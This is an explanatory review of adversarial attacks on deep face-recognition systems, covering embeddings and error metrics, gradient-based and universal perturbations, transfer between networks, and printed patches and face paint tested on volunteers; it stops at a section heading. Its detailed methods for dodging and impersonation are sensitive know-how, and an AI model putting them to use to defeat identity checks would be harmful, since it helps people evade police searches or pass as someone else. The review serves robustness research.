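# Adversarial attacks on deep face recognition, and what the hidden layers reveal about them

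## How a deep network recognises a face and how its errors are measured

Face recognition automatically matches people by photographs of their faces. Phones use it to unlock, airports to check travellers, and police forces to search mugshot archives. Since the mid-2010s the leading systems have used deep neural networks, programs whose many layers of arithmetic learn from large collections of labelled photographs instead of following hand-written rules. Like other image-recognising networks, they can give a wrong answer after a small, calculated change to the pixels, although a person looking at the same image notices nothing odd. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) reviews the problem for systems that now authenticate mobile payments, among other uses.

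In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018), a group at IIIT-Delhi and IBM, measured how much altered images degrade the performance of face networks, detected the alterations from the behaviour of the networks' inner layers, and then switched off the parts that the alterations disturbed most, all in one system. Goswami, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) extended the work to more attacks and another image collection in *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition*. Understanding this work requires knowing what the layers compute and how a score becomes a decision.

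### From photograph to score

*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes a face-recognition system as working in two phases. During enrolment, the system converts a photograph of a known person into a compact list of numbers and stores the list. During recognition, it converts a new photograph in the same way and compares the result with the stored lists.

The new photograph might show a traveller at a border gate. A face detector, usually a neural network itself, draws a box round the face. An alignment step then finds landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates and scales the crop to put them in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, Google's 2015 network, from 98.87% to 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photographs taken outside the laboratory. The recognition network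 receives a small square image, in many current systems 112 by 112 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 37,632 numbers.

The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. A convolutional layer has many filters, each a small grid of weights (say 3 by 3) learned in training. The layer slides each filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A high sum means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge between dark and light. Each filter's sums form a map, called its activation. A rule called ReLU then replaces negative values with zero, and a pooling step may shrink each map by keeping only the largest value in each small block.

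The next layer applies its own filters to these maps rather than to the photograph, so it detects combinations of the patterns found by the previous layer. After enough layers, a filter can respond to something as complex as the shape of an eye socket. A network's depth is the number of layers it has.

Goswami and colleagues write $\phi_i(I)$ for the response of layer $i$ to the image $I$, which is a list of all the numbers that layer produces. $\phi_i(I)_z$ is the $z$-th number in the list, and $\phi_{ij}(I)$ is the map from filter $j$ alone. They count 20 intermediate layers in VGG-Face, one of their test networks, so a single photograph produces 20 such lists. In a plain stack like this one, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. A disturbance in the pixels can therefore reach the network's output only through the intermediate layers, which is the reason to look for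 it there.

At the far end the network delivers the embedding, a vector that usually holds a few hundred numbers. Scars, expression and age all go into it together with the features that mark identity, and Kim and colleagues point out that nobody can easily work out afterwards which of them produced a match. To compare two embeddings $a$ and $b$, most current systems take the cosine of the angle between them:

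$$\operatorname{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. Some systems instead use the ordinary (Euclidean) distance, where a small value means a good match. For vectors of length 1 the choice makes no real difference, since the squared distance equals $2-2\operatorname{sim}(a,b)$. If the similarity exceeds a fixed similarity threshold, the system classifies the two photographs as the same person and the gate opens.

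### Verification, identification and classification

In verification, the system makes one comparison to check a claimed identity, such as that of a traveller at a border gate. In identification, it compares one face with many, such as every photograph in a police archive. Kim and colleagues divide identification into closed retrieval, which assumes that the person is in the archive and only ranks the candidates, and open search, which must also be able to report that there is no match.

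Open search also needs a threshold, but a much stricter one. A threshold that wrongly accepts one different-person pair in 100,000 is respectable at a gate. In a search through 12.4 million faces, the size of the archive in one test by NIST (the US standards institute), the same threshold would return about 124 wrong candidates per search.

An ordinary image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, and neither task works that way. Face networks are often trained as classifiers, however. VGG-Face, for example, learned from 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people. The traveller is almost certainly not one of those people, and retraining the network for each new passport would be impractical. Engineers therefore drop the list of names after training and keep the embedding, hoping that a network that has learned to separate thousands of people will also separate people it has not seen.

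To fool a face system, an attacker must move a score across a threshold, whereas fooling a classifier means pushing the image out of one label's region and into another's. The target can be any stored embedding, including that of someone who never appeared in the training data. This difference may well favour the attacker. Goswami and colleagues cite 2017 work by Rozsa and others, who crafted images to imitate the inner-layer features of another person's photograph and found that systems that compare features by distance were more vulnerable to this than networks that output a label directly.

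### Counting errors at a threshold

A threshold can wrongly reject a same-person pair or wrongly accept a different-person pair, and moving it to reduce one kind of error increases the other. The genuine accept rate (GAR) is the share of same-person pairs that score above the threshold, and the false accept rate (FAR) is the share of different-person pairs that do.

An invented example shows how they change together. Ten same-person pairs score 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.77, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58, 0.49 and 0.37. Of twenty different-person pairs, five score 0.61, 0.54, 0.44, 0.39 and 0.33, and the other fifteen score below 0.30.

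| Threshold | Same-person pairs accepted | GAR | Different-person pairs accepted | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| 0.45 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| 0.35 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 4 of 20 | 20% |

A GAR means little by itself, since a threshold of zero would accept every genuine pair. Researchers therefore fix the FAR first, set the threshold to match and report the GAR at that threshold. The system in the example has a GAR of 80% at 5% FAR. Twenty different-person pairs are too few to measure its GAR at 1% FAR, because a single wrong acceptance is already a FAR of 5%. Real tests therefore need very large numbers of comparisons.

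Goswami and colleagues report GAR at 1% FAR throughout. They alter a random half of the images in a collection, recompute all the scores and read off the new rate. The 2019 article also plots a curve of GAR against FAR for each kind of alteration. Reading each curve at 1% FAR lets the threshold shift with the altered scores, whereas a working border gate keeps the threshold it had before the attack. The resulting GAR therefore measures how well the system could still tell people apart if its threshold were reset, not how many travellers a given gate would turn away.

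### What the attacker wants and knows

In impersonation, the attacker tries to get the system to accept them as a specific other person. In dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, the attacker tries to avoid being matched with their own record. Attackers would naturally use impersonation against access control and dodging against law enforcement.

With the example's threshold of 0.55, a dodger needs to lower the same-person pair's score of 0.58 by just over 0.03. An impersonator whose face already scores 0.54 against the victim's needs to raise that score by just over 0.01, while one who starts at 0.20 needs to raise it by more than 0.35. A higher threshold makes impersonation harder but dodging easier, so an operator cannot solve the problem by changing the threshold.

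In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's design and parameters and can compute how each pixel affects the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the parameters. The attacker often computes the perturbation on a different network and relies on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one network to work on another. Kilany and Mahfouz add an intermediate case, in which the attacker uses the target network to train a generator of perturbed faces and needs no access to it afterwards. An attacker who knows the network may not know its defences, and an attack built around both is called an adaptive attack. Goswami and colleagues also test visible distortions, such as black grid lines, which require no knowledge of the network and are not aimed at a particular victim.

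All of this concerns changes to the image file. A mask, or a photograph held up to the camera, changes the scene that the camera records, whereas a perturbation alters the pixels after the camera has recorded the image. Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*, divide a recognition system into sensor, feature extractor and matcher. In those terms, the mask enters at the sensor and the perturbed image enters between the sensor and the extractor. The two kinds of attack can overlap. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues computed patterns for spectacle frames, which an attacker could then wear.

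### The networks and photographs in the experiments

Goswami and colleagues tested four deep networks and, for comparison, a commercial matcher that does not use deep learning. The table gives their GAR at 1% FAR on unaltered photographs from two collections, MEDS and PaSC.

| System | Design | MEDS | PaSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | Deep convolutional network with 11 convolutional blocks | 78.4% (2018), 60.1% (2019) | 54.3% (2018), 31.2% (2019) |
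| OpenFace | Open-source version of FaceNet | 66.7% | 39.4% |
| LightCNN | Small convolutional network with five convolutional layers; its training data covered 99,891 people | 89.3% | 60.1% |
| L-CSSE | Autoencoder (a network that learns to rebuild its own input) with an added penalty that uses the identity labels | 89.1% | 61.2% |
| Commercial matcher | Undisclosed, not deep learning | 24.1% | 40.3% |

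VGG-Face has two entries because the 2018 paper and the 2019 article report different baselines for it, 18 points apart on MEDS and 23 on PaSC. The other rows are the same in both. The size of VGG-Face's loss under any attack therefore depends on which baseline is used.

PaSC, the Point and Shoot Challenge, is a collection of images taken with consumer cameras. The experiments use 4,688 of its frontal photographs, of 293 people, split into two halves. Comparing each image in one half with each in the other gives about 5.5 million scores. Nearly all of these are for pairs of different people, so 1% FAR on PaSC means roughly 55,000 wrong acceptances. The group also took 858 frontal images from MEDS, the Multiple Encounters Dataset, and compared each with every other. In 2019, Goswami and colleagues added MBGC, the Multiple Biometric Grand Challenge, with 34,729 face images of 570 people in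 two versions, one JPEG-compressed to 8 kilobytes per image and the other to 20.

Multi-PIE is a laboratory collection of 755,370 images of 337 people, taken under 19 lighting conditions and from 15 viewpoints, according to *A Review on Automatic Facial Expression Recognition Systems*. Goswami and colleagues used its frontal images to train their detector and to find the filters most sensitive to distortion, and kept PaSC and MEDS for testing. A detector that works on PaSC therefore works on at least some cameras and people that were not in its training data.

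Face recognition has improved a lot since these baselines. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* reports that, on booking photographs, the best algorithms in NIST's current one-to-one tests miss 0.20% of same-person pairs while accepting one different-person pair in 100,000. That is a GAR of 99.8% at 0.001% FAR, a false accept rate a thousand times stricter than Goswami's. Some of the gap arises because the booking photographs are easier than those in PaSC, but a good part of it must be progress.

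The first of two changes inside the networks was to their layers. Many systems now use ResNets, very deep convolutional networks with shortcuts that carry a signal past some of the layers. Others use vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compare each patch with all the others. Kim and colleagues consider neither type better overall, since transformers do slightly better on some benchmarks but need more training data. *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (2026) includes both types in a comparison table. Much of what follows about single filters comes from work on convolutional networks and has no exact counterpart in a transformer.

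The other change is the training objective. *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) counts ArcFace among the most widely used objectives of the newer, margin-based type. During training each person $j$ has a direction in the embedding space, and $\theta_j$ is the angle between that direction and the embedding of the current photograph. For a photograph of person $y$, ArcFace minimises

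$$-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where $s$ is a scaling factor and $m$ the margin. The margin is a handicap. If it is 30 degrees, a photograph that lies 40 degrees from its own person's direction counts as though it lay at 70, and training keeps pulling it closer long after an ordinary classifier would have been satisfied. The result is tight clusters with gaps between them. AdaFace, a later variant, adjusts the margin to the quality of each image, so that hopelessly blurred faces do less damage to the training.

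*Ghost Attack* (2026), a study of impersonation that still includes VGG-Face alongside ArcFace and AdaFace, argues that the wider separation makes ArcFace harder to attack. This is plausible when an impersonator relies on a natural likeness. But the margin acts on the embedding angles of the training photographs, and the formula does not limit how far a calculated change to the pixels can move an embedding.

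## How adversarial perturbations are computed and how far they carry

A white-box attacker looks for the change to a photograph that moves the similarity score furthest in the desired direction while remaining too small for a person to notice. This is an optimisation problem much like training the network, except that the attacker adjusts the photograph instead of the network's weights.

### The objective and its bound

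Write $x$ for the attacker's photograph, $F(x)$ for its embedding, $t$ for the photograph on file and $\delta$ for the perturbation, which has one number for each colour value. An impersonator uses the victim's photograph as $t$ and looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ \operatorname{sim}\big(F(x+\delta),F(t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

A dodger uses a photograph of their own face as $t$ and minimises the same quantity. Neither attacker needs the true optimum, because any $\delta$ that moves the score across the threshold is enough. Kilany and Mahfouz, in their 2025 survey in *Scientific Reports*, call these evasion attacks, as distinct from poisoning attacks, which plant altered images in the training data.

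The bound $\varepsilon$ is meant to keep the change to an image too small to notice, and the size of that change can be measured in several ways. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a bound of 8/255 lets each colour value move by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If every one of the 37,632 values in a 112 by 112 colour image moves by 2/255, the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 0.008 and the $\ell_2$ norm is 1.52, so a bound can only be interpreted if the norm is known. Neither norm measures visibility very well, since sliding the whole picture sideways by one pixel is invisible but has a large norm.

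*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2024) calls attacks with such a bound "restricted". Unrestricted attacks, which may add make-up or edit facial features, only have to produce a believable face. The distinction matters when comparing success rates because unrestricted attacks have far more freedom to change the image.

### Following the gradient

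The gradient $\nabla_x \operatorname{sim}$ lists, for each of the 37,632 inputs, how fast the score rises as that input increases. The network's software already computes gradients for training and delivers this one in a single backward pass. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, takes one step along it:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\operatorname{sim}(F(x),F(t))\big)$$

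The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, in which to change each input. An $\ell_\infty$ bound lets each input change by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others, so there is no reason to change any of them by less. An attacker trying to dodge recognition subtracts the step instead of adding it.

One long step trusts the gradient at the starting point too far. The iterated form takes many short steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

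$$x_{k+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\operatorname{sim}(F(x_k),F(t))\big)\Big),\qquad x_0=x$$

Clip keeps each value within $\varepsilon$ of the original and inside the valid range. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (Zhong and Deng, 2020) uses steps of 1/255, an $\varepsilon$ of 10/255 and about 13 iterations. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure, usually with a random starting point within $\varepsilon$ of the original.

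Both methods began as attacks on classifiers, where they use the gradient of the training loss for the correct label. *AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023) replaces that loss with cosine similarity and shows the result on one photograph of Tiger Woods. ArcFace accepts two photographs as the same person if their similarity is above 0.36, its threshold at a 0.1% false accept rate. The altered photograph scores 0.27 against the original after the single-step attack and 0.12 after PGD, although the PGD noise is easier to see. A different attack, which shifts the facial landmarks slightly instead of adding noise, lowers the score to 0.33. All three scores are below the threshold, but one photograph is not enough to estimate a success rate.

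In a dodging attack, a photograph compared with itself has a similarity of 1. This is the maximum, so the gradient is zero and a single gradient step doesn't change the image. The attacker has to start from a slightly noisy copy or compare with a different photograph of the same person.

### A linear example

It seems odd that a change of two steps in 255 could turn a clear rejection into an acceptance. Suppose the score were a plain weighted sum of the inputs, $s(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and weights whose average size is 0.001. Changing a single input from black to white would typically move the score by only about 0.001.

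The sign attack moves every input by 2/255 in whichever direction helps, so all the contributions add up:

$$37{,}632\times 0.001\times\tfrac{2}{255}\approx 0.30$$

A pair that scored 0.20 now scores about 0.50, well over a threshold of 0.40. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have size 0.001, noise with random signs typically moves the score by about 0.0015, nearly 200 times less. A network can therefore tolerate camera noise and still fail on a calculated change that is no larger.

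By the same arithmetic, moving the score by 0.20 takes about 1.4 steps per input when the attacker can alter the whole picture. If the attacker can alter only a tenth of the picture, such as a pair of spectacles, the same change in score takes nearly 14 steps per input, which starts to be visible.

Close to any given photograph, a real network behaves approximately like a weighted sum, with the gradient as the weights. The iterated attack recomputes the gradient at each step. The approximation holds only locally, because the network is nonlinear and a cosine cannot exceed 1.

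### Looking for the smallest change

FGSM spends its whole allowance whether it needs to or not. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016), looks for the shortest way across the decision boundary. For a face matcher with threshold $\tau$, let $g(x)=\operatorname{sim}(F(x),F(t))-\tau$, which is negative for a rejected pair and positive for an accepted one. DeepFool treats $g$ as linear around the current image and takes the shortest step that would bring it to zero:

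$$\delta_k=-\frac{g(x_k)}{\|\nabla g(x_k)\|_2^2}\,\nabla g(x_k)$$

DeepFool then recomputes the gradient and repeats until the decision changes. In the linear example with equal weights, one iteration gives the exact answer, the 1.4 steps per input found above. The original version, for classifiers, calculates this for every competing label and moves toward the nearest boundary. The resulting image is only just across the boundary, so rounding or compressing it may undo the attack.

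Carlini and Wagner (2017) put the size of the change and the success of the attack into one expression. For the same matcher, their $\ell_2$ attack becomes

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\big(\tau+\kappa-\operatorname{sim}(F(x+\delta),F(t)),\,0\big)$$

The second term is a penalty that falls to zero once the score clears the threshold by a chosen margin $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms, and the attack searches for the smallest $c$ that still succeeds. The attack takes far more steps than FGSM and usually finds much smaller perturbations. A larger $\kappa$ makes the adversarial image more robust but requires a larger perturbation.

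The elastic-net attack, which Chen and colleagues published in 2018, adds one more term:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2+\beta\|\delta\|_1+c\cdot\max\big(\tau+\kappa-\operatorname{sim}(F(x+\delta),F(t)),\,0\big)$$

The term $\|\delta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes. After each gradient step, the algorithm resets every input whose change is below $\beta$ to its original value and shrinks the other changes by $\beta$. The resulting perturbation leaves many pixels untouched and concentrates the change in the rest. With $\beta=0$, the algorithm reduces to the Carlini-Wagner attack.

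All of these methods compute a fresh perturbation for each photograph. In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that a single pattern $v$ can work for most images at once. For dodging, with $x$ and $x'$ two photographs of the same person, a universal perturbation has to satisfy

$$\Pr\big[\operatorname{sim}(F(x+v),F(x'))<\tau\big]\ \ge\ 1-\eta,\qquad \|v\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

where $\eta$ is the share of failures that the attacker tolerates. The algorithm goes through a collection of images. Whenever the current $v$ fails on one, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that would succeed, adds it to $v$ and shrinks the sum back inside the bound. It repeats this until $v$ works on enough of the collection. Goswami and colleagues drew on all four of these attacks, from DeepFool to the universal kind, to test their detector.

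On faces, universal perturbations work much less well than perturbations computed for each person. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) compares perturbations computed on ArcFace and tested on six networks, including ArcFace. The universal pattern from GD-UAP kept the right person out of first place in 5.7% of searches on average. OPOM, which computes one pattern per person and reuses it on all of that person's photographs, did so in 58.0%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the universal approach, because GD-UAP learns its pattern without any face images.

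### Copying another person's features

Sabour and colleagues (2016) aimed at the hidden layers instead of the output. With $\phi_i(I)$ again for the response of layer $i$ to an image, they start from a source image $I_s$, choose a guide image $I_g$ and solve

$$\min_{I}\ \|\phi_i(I)-\phi_i(I_g)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|I-I_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The result looks like the source to a person, but from layer $i$ onwards, a plain stack of layers computes nearly the same values as it would for the guide.

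Rozsa and colleagues applied this idea to face networks in 2017 with an attack called LOTS. It follows the gradient of the same squared distance and scales each step so that the most affected pixel value changes by 1 on the 0–255 scale. Unlike a sign attack, LOTS keeps the proportions of the gradient, so pixels with little effect on the distance hardly change. They found that matchers that compare features by distance were more vulnerable than classifiers.

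In a classifier, the copied features must still pass through the remaining layers and give the target label a higher score than every other label. A matcher has no competing labels and compares the copied embedding directly, so any progress on the attack's objective also improves the match score.

An impersonator's embedding also needs to match the target's only loosely. ArcFace's cosine similarity threshold of 0.36 corresponds to an angle of 69 degrees, and the embeddings of unrelated people are roughly 90 degrees apart, so an impersonator has to reduce the angle by only about 21 degrees.

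Zhong and Deng compared impersonation attacks that target a face's embedding with attacks that target its label. They trained the same 50-layer network on four face datasets, then computed attacks on one copy and tested them on another. The label attack needs a label, but a person outside the training set has no correct one, so Zhong and Deng used the label the network predicted. With the iterated method and a bound of 10/255, the embedding attack succeeded more often in all twelve pairings. For example, when attacks computed on the network trained on VGGFace2 were tested on the one trained on WebFace, the embedding attack succeeded in 65.95% of 10,000 attempts and the label attack in 31.92%.

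### Transfer and why it is partial

A black-box attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a network whose parameters they do have. Suppose that, in the linear example, the target network's weights are the same size as the surrogate's but have the same sign for only 60% of the inputs. The perturbation then lowers the score through the other 40%, so only a fifth of its effect transfers, and the score rises by 0.06 instead of 0.30. The pair that started at 0.20 ends at 0.26 and stays rejected. With a bound of 10/255 instead of 2/255, the same partial agreement raises the score by about 0.30 and the pair passes. Black-box studies therefore use bounds of 8/255 to 16/255, where a white-box attacker could use smaller ones.

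In *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, Li and Shao (2025) give a full grid of such results for four face networks at a bound of 8/255. They use MI-FGSM, the iterated sign method with momentum, which keeps a running sum of past gradients, $g_{k+1}=\mu g_k+\nabla/\|\nabla\|_1$, and steps along the sign of that sum. This smooths out directions peculiar to a single step. Each cell gives the percentage success rate for dodging, then for impersonation.

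| Computed on | FaceNet | SphereFace | CosFace | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 100 / 100 | 70.1 / 44.7 | 62.2 / 39.8 | 45.4 / 23.9 |
| SphereFace | 63.2 / 27.9 | 100 / 100 | 95.6 / 81.0 | 62.4 / 47.5 |
| CosFace | 61.5 / 29.5 | 92.3 / 74.2 | 100 / 100 | 67.2 / 49.7 |
| ArcFace | 61.6 / 29.9 | 82.2 / 67.5 | 78.7 / 63.4 | 100 / 100 |

The diagonal is the white-box case, where the attack never fails. Off the diagonal, dodging transfers better than impersonation in every cell. A dodger can leave in any direction, while an impersonator has to arrive near one particular embedding. (In a second grid, of lightweight networks, a few pairings go the other way, so this is a tendency and not a law.)

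SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace all use margin-based training objectives, and perturbations transfer between them more easily than to or from FaceNet. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) found the same grouping when they attacked a system that replaces faces in photographs with synthetic ones and relies on ArcFace to make the new identity different from the old. They measured how often recognisers could still match the output to the original person at 0.1% FAR. Without an attack, the rate was 0.2%. Perturbations computed on ArcFace raised it to 20.1%, those from ElasticFace and CosFace to 8.9% and 8.5%, and those from FaceNet to 1.7%. Perturbations from an object classifier that was not trained to recognise faces had about the same effect as FaceNet's, raising the rate to 1.8%.

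The pattern also appears in deepfake detectors, which judge whether a face is synthetic rather than identify it. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 3,540 source-target pairs among 60 detectors. Attacks transferred better between detectors that shared an architecture or training data, although which similarity mattered most depended on the attack. A detector could also resist attacks from one surrogate but be vulnerable to those from another, which is a good reason to distrust black-box figures based on a single surrogate.

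Li and Shao mapped which parts of a face most influence the similarity score and found that the maps differ even between accurate networks. One network may rely on regions that another largely ignores, so a perturbation that disrupts the regions important to the surrogate may leave intact those important to the target. The surrogate's own map also changes as the noise builds up, so they added up the maps from successive steps and attacked every region that had been important at any point. Together with random resizing of the image, this raised the success rate of dodging attacks transferred from FaceNet to ArcFace from 45.4% to 67.7%.

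Most other methods for better transfer also try to stop the perturbation from fitting one network too closely. Zhong and Deng switch off randomly chosen activations in the surrogate at every step, so each step uses a slightly different network. On their hardest pairing, from WebFace to the much larger MS-Celeb-1M collection, transfer rose from 4.95% to 25.82%, and to 64.00% with momentum and random image transformations added. Some of that gain may come from running more steps, since the dropout version ran for up to 1,500 and the plain one for about 13. Zhou and colleagues go further and train a family of surrogates, some from random starting weights, saving copies at intermediate stages of training.

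### Success rates on current networks

An attacker who has the model's parameters nearly always succeeds. The diagonal of Li and Shao's grid shows perfect success, and *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports that the white-box success rate of 20-step PGD rises from 26.4% at an $\ell_2$ bound of 0.25 to 99.8% at looser bounds. A bound of 0.25 allows only a very small change if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

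Black-box rates are harder to determine, partly because many tests process photographs differently from deployed systems, as Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) report in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*. They read the code of published methods for protecting one's photographs against recognition, which are dodging attacks used for privacy. Most of the tests shrink the whole photograph to the network's input size or crop it to the detector's box. A deployed system also aligns the face, so it samples the pixels at different places, and in their data it enlarges the face by a factor of 1.28.

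They ran the same files through both procedures, using 1,000 photographs and thresholds set for 1% FAR in each case. An attack succeeds when the altered photograph no longer matches the unaltered one. The older networks are four recognisers from 2016 to 2019, each attacked with surrogates chosen from the other three. The newer networks are three recent recognisers that were never used as surrogates.

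| Attack | Older, whole photo | Older, aligned | Newer, whole photo | Newer, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, bound 16/255 | 54.8% | 24.4% | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| The same, computed through the alignment step | 68.2% | 74.6% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| Attack that concentrates its changes on the face | 92.9% | 86.0% | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, computed through the alignment step | 95.9% | 98.2% | 93.0% | 83.9% |

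The drop from 40.9% to 1.9% is surprising because neither the images nor the networks changed. MI-FGSM produces fine-grained noise that fits one sampling grid. Shifting that grid by half an output pixel cut the attack's success on one of the older networks from 66.0% to 10.5%. Some of the apparent transfer between networks therefore occurs only because the surrogate and target resize the image in the same way. FaceNet takes larger inputs than the other three networks, which may partly explain why it appears distant from them in such tests.

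Alignment does not protect the newer recognisers against an attacker who includes the alignment step in the calculation. The plain attack then recovers to 47.3% and the concentrated one reaches 83.9%. The concentrated attack is the same group's earlier work, and the correction weakens it somewhat too. The 1% FAR threshold is also lenient compared with those in real deployments, and a stricter one would make dodging easier.

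The perturbation bound matters at least as much as the method. In a separately generated set of 300 photographs, MI-FGSM's success rate on aligned faces was 0.5% at 8/255, 37.4% at 16/255 and 91.1% at 32/255, where the noise is probably easy to see. Like alignment, the choice of face detector also matters. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite 2025 work by Croft and others, who ran adversarial faces through seven detectors and found that the outcome depended on which one they used.

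Results on commercial services are closer to the aligned figures. MI-FGSM scored 72.0% in the whole-photograph test and 13.0% in the aligned test, compared with 13.1% on Face++ and 8.0% on Amazon Rekognition.

Impersonation figures have a different flaw, which is that the match thresholds are often too lenient. Ten of the thirteen methods in the survey by Parlayıcı and colleagues use the same four thresholds, which date back to 2021 and are supposed to give 1% FAR. On whole photographs, these thresholds accept 2.3% to 5.4% of different-person pairs without any attack. *Adv-TGD* (2026), an impersonation attack that generates altered faces with a diffusion model, reports that between 0.80% and 13.60% of its unaltered pairs already counted as successes on the same four recognisers, depending on the recogniser and the image collection. When Parlayıcı and colleagues corrected the thresholds, the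 success rates in their own runs of two make-up attacks fell from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN and from 31.6% to 14.7% for DiffAM. DiffAM's original paper reports 75.79%, which they could not reproduce even with the old thresholds.

Strict thresholds do not stop every impersonation. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) drops the limit on perturbation size and generates synthetic faces whose embeddings land near the victim's. At high-security thresholds, this worked in 76.83% of white-box attempts and in 32.63% to 89.27% of black-box ones. Against Amazon's CompareFaces service, the success rate exceeded 92.80% at a confidence threshold of 99. Some of the generated faces scored higher than genuine pairs do, even though they do not look like the victim. The attack needs no photograph of the attacker, so its results are little evidence about small perturbations, but they suggest that raising the threshold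 is a weak defence for a system that accepts image files.

### Printed and worn perturbations

An attacker who stands in front of a camera cannot edit the file. Whatever they wear has to survive printing, a changing pose, uneven light and the camera's own processing. Researchers therefore optimise the average score over many simulated conditions $T$:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\operatorname{sim}\big(F(T(x+\delta)),F(t)\big)\big]$$

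A pattern designed to work on average across different head poses and lighting conditions works less well under any single condition than a pattern made for that condition alone. As the linear example suggests, it also has to be visible because it covers only part of the face.

Sharif and colleagues showed in 2016 that printed spectacle frames, worn in front of a camera, can fool face recognition networks for both dodging and impersonation. They tested this white-box attack indoors, on networks that chose from a fixed list of people. Its success rates do not carry over to a modern matcher with a threshold.

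Later work moved to stickers, masks and entire surfaces. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes AT3D, a 3D-printed textured mesh that fits over part of the face. Its designers searched over the few dozen coefficients of a standard face-shape model rather than over all the points of a mesh, and the result transferred better to unseen networks. Limiting a perturbation to plausible faces seems to remove some of the detail that affects only the surrogate.

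*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) tested a printed forehead patch on ten people in indoor and outdoor light. The attack needed only ArcFace's scores, not its parameters. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of video frames, and FaceNet, which was not used to design the patch, did so in 92% to 99%. The higher rate on FaceNet mostly reflects that network's weakness, so a single figure for "black-box success" means little without the name of the network.

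Impersonation with a patch is harder to judge. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports success rates of 54% on a ResNet50 and 27% on FaceNet. But the ResNet50 gave random strangers an average similarity of 68% without a patch, so it barely distinguished between people. The FaceNet result is more informative because strangers averaged only 20% there. On FaceNet, the patch raised the average similarity to the chosen victim from 18% to 48%.

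The most thorough recent test with people is *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), which optimised simple stripes and chevrons to disrupt recognition of any face. The researchers painted three patterns on the faces of 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances. Ten networks recognised the unpainted volunteers with an average accuracy of 99.5%. A random pattern lowered this to 94.9%, and the best optimised one lowered it to 80.2%.

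Accuracy varied widely between networks. With the best pattern, one version of FaceNet fell to 48.7%, while a 100-layer ResNet stayed at 95.0% and the three transformer-based networks stayed above 90%. The attack was much stronger in simulation. When an image generator applied the same pattern to photographs, average accuracy was 26.2%, and the 100-layer ResNet's accuracy was only 11.7%. The simulation was useful for choosing between patterns but greatly overestimated how well they would work on skin.

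Volunteers who kept their glasses on were about 1.9 points easier to recognise, perhaps because the frames interrupted the pattern. The light was even, the image quality was high and all the photographs of a person came from the same day, which makes recognition easy and dodging hard. Paint still pushed the scores of same-person pairs towards the threshold, though often not past it. Several volunteers reported that Face ID did not unlock their phones while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect this is because phones use a stricter threshold, but they did not test it.

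## Errors caused by grid lines, bit flips and covered features

The face paint experiment used visible patterns optimised against face networks. Goswami and colleagues made cruder changes without using a network. They drew black lines across photographs, flipped bits in random pixels and covered parts of the face, then measured how well five recognition systems could still tell people apart.

### The five distortions

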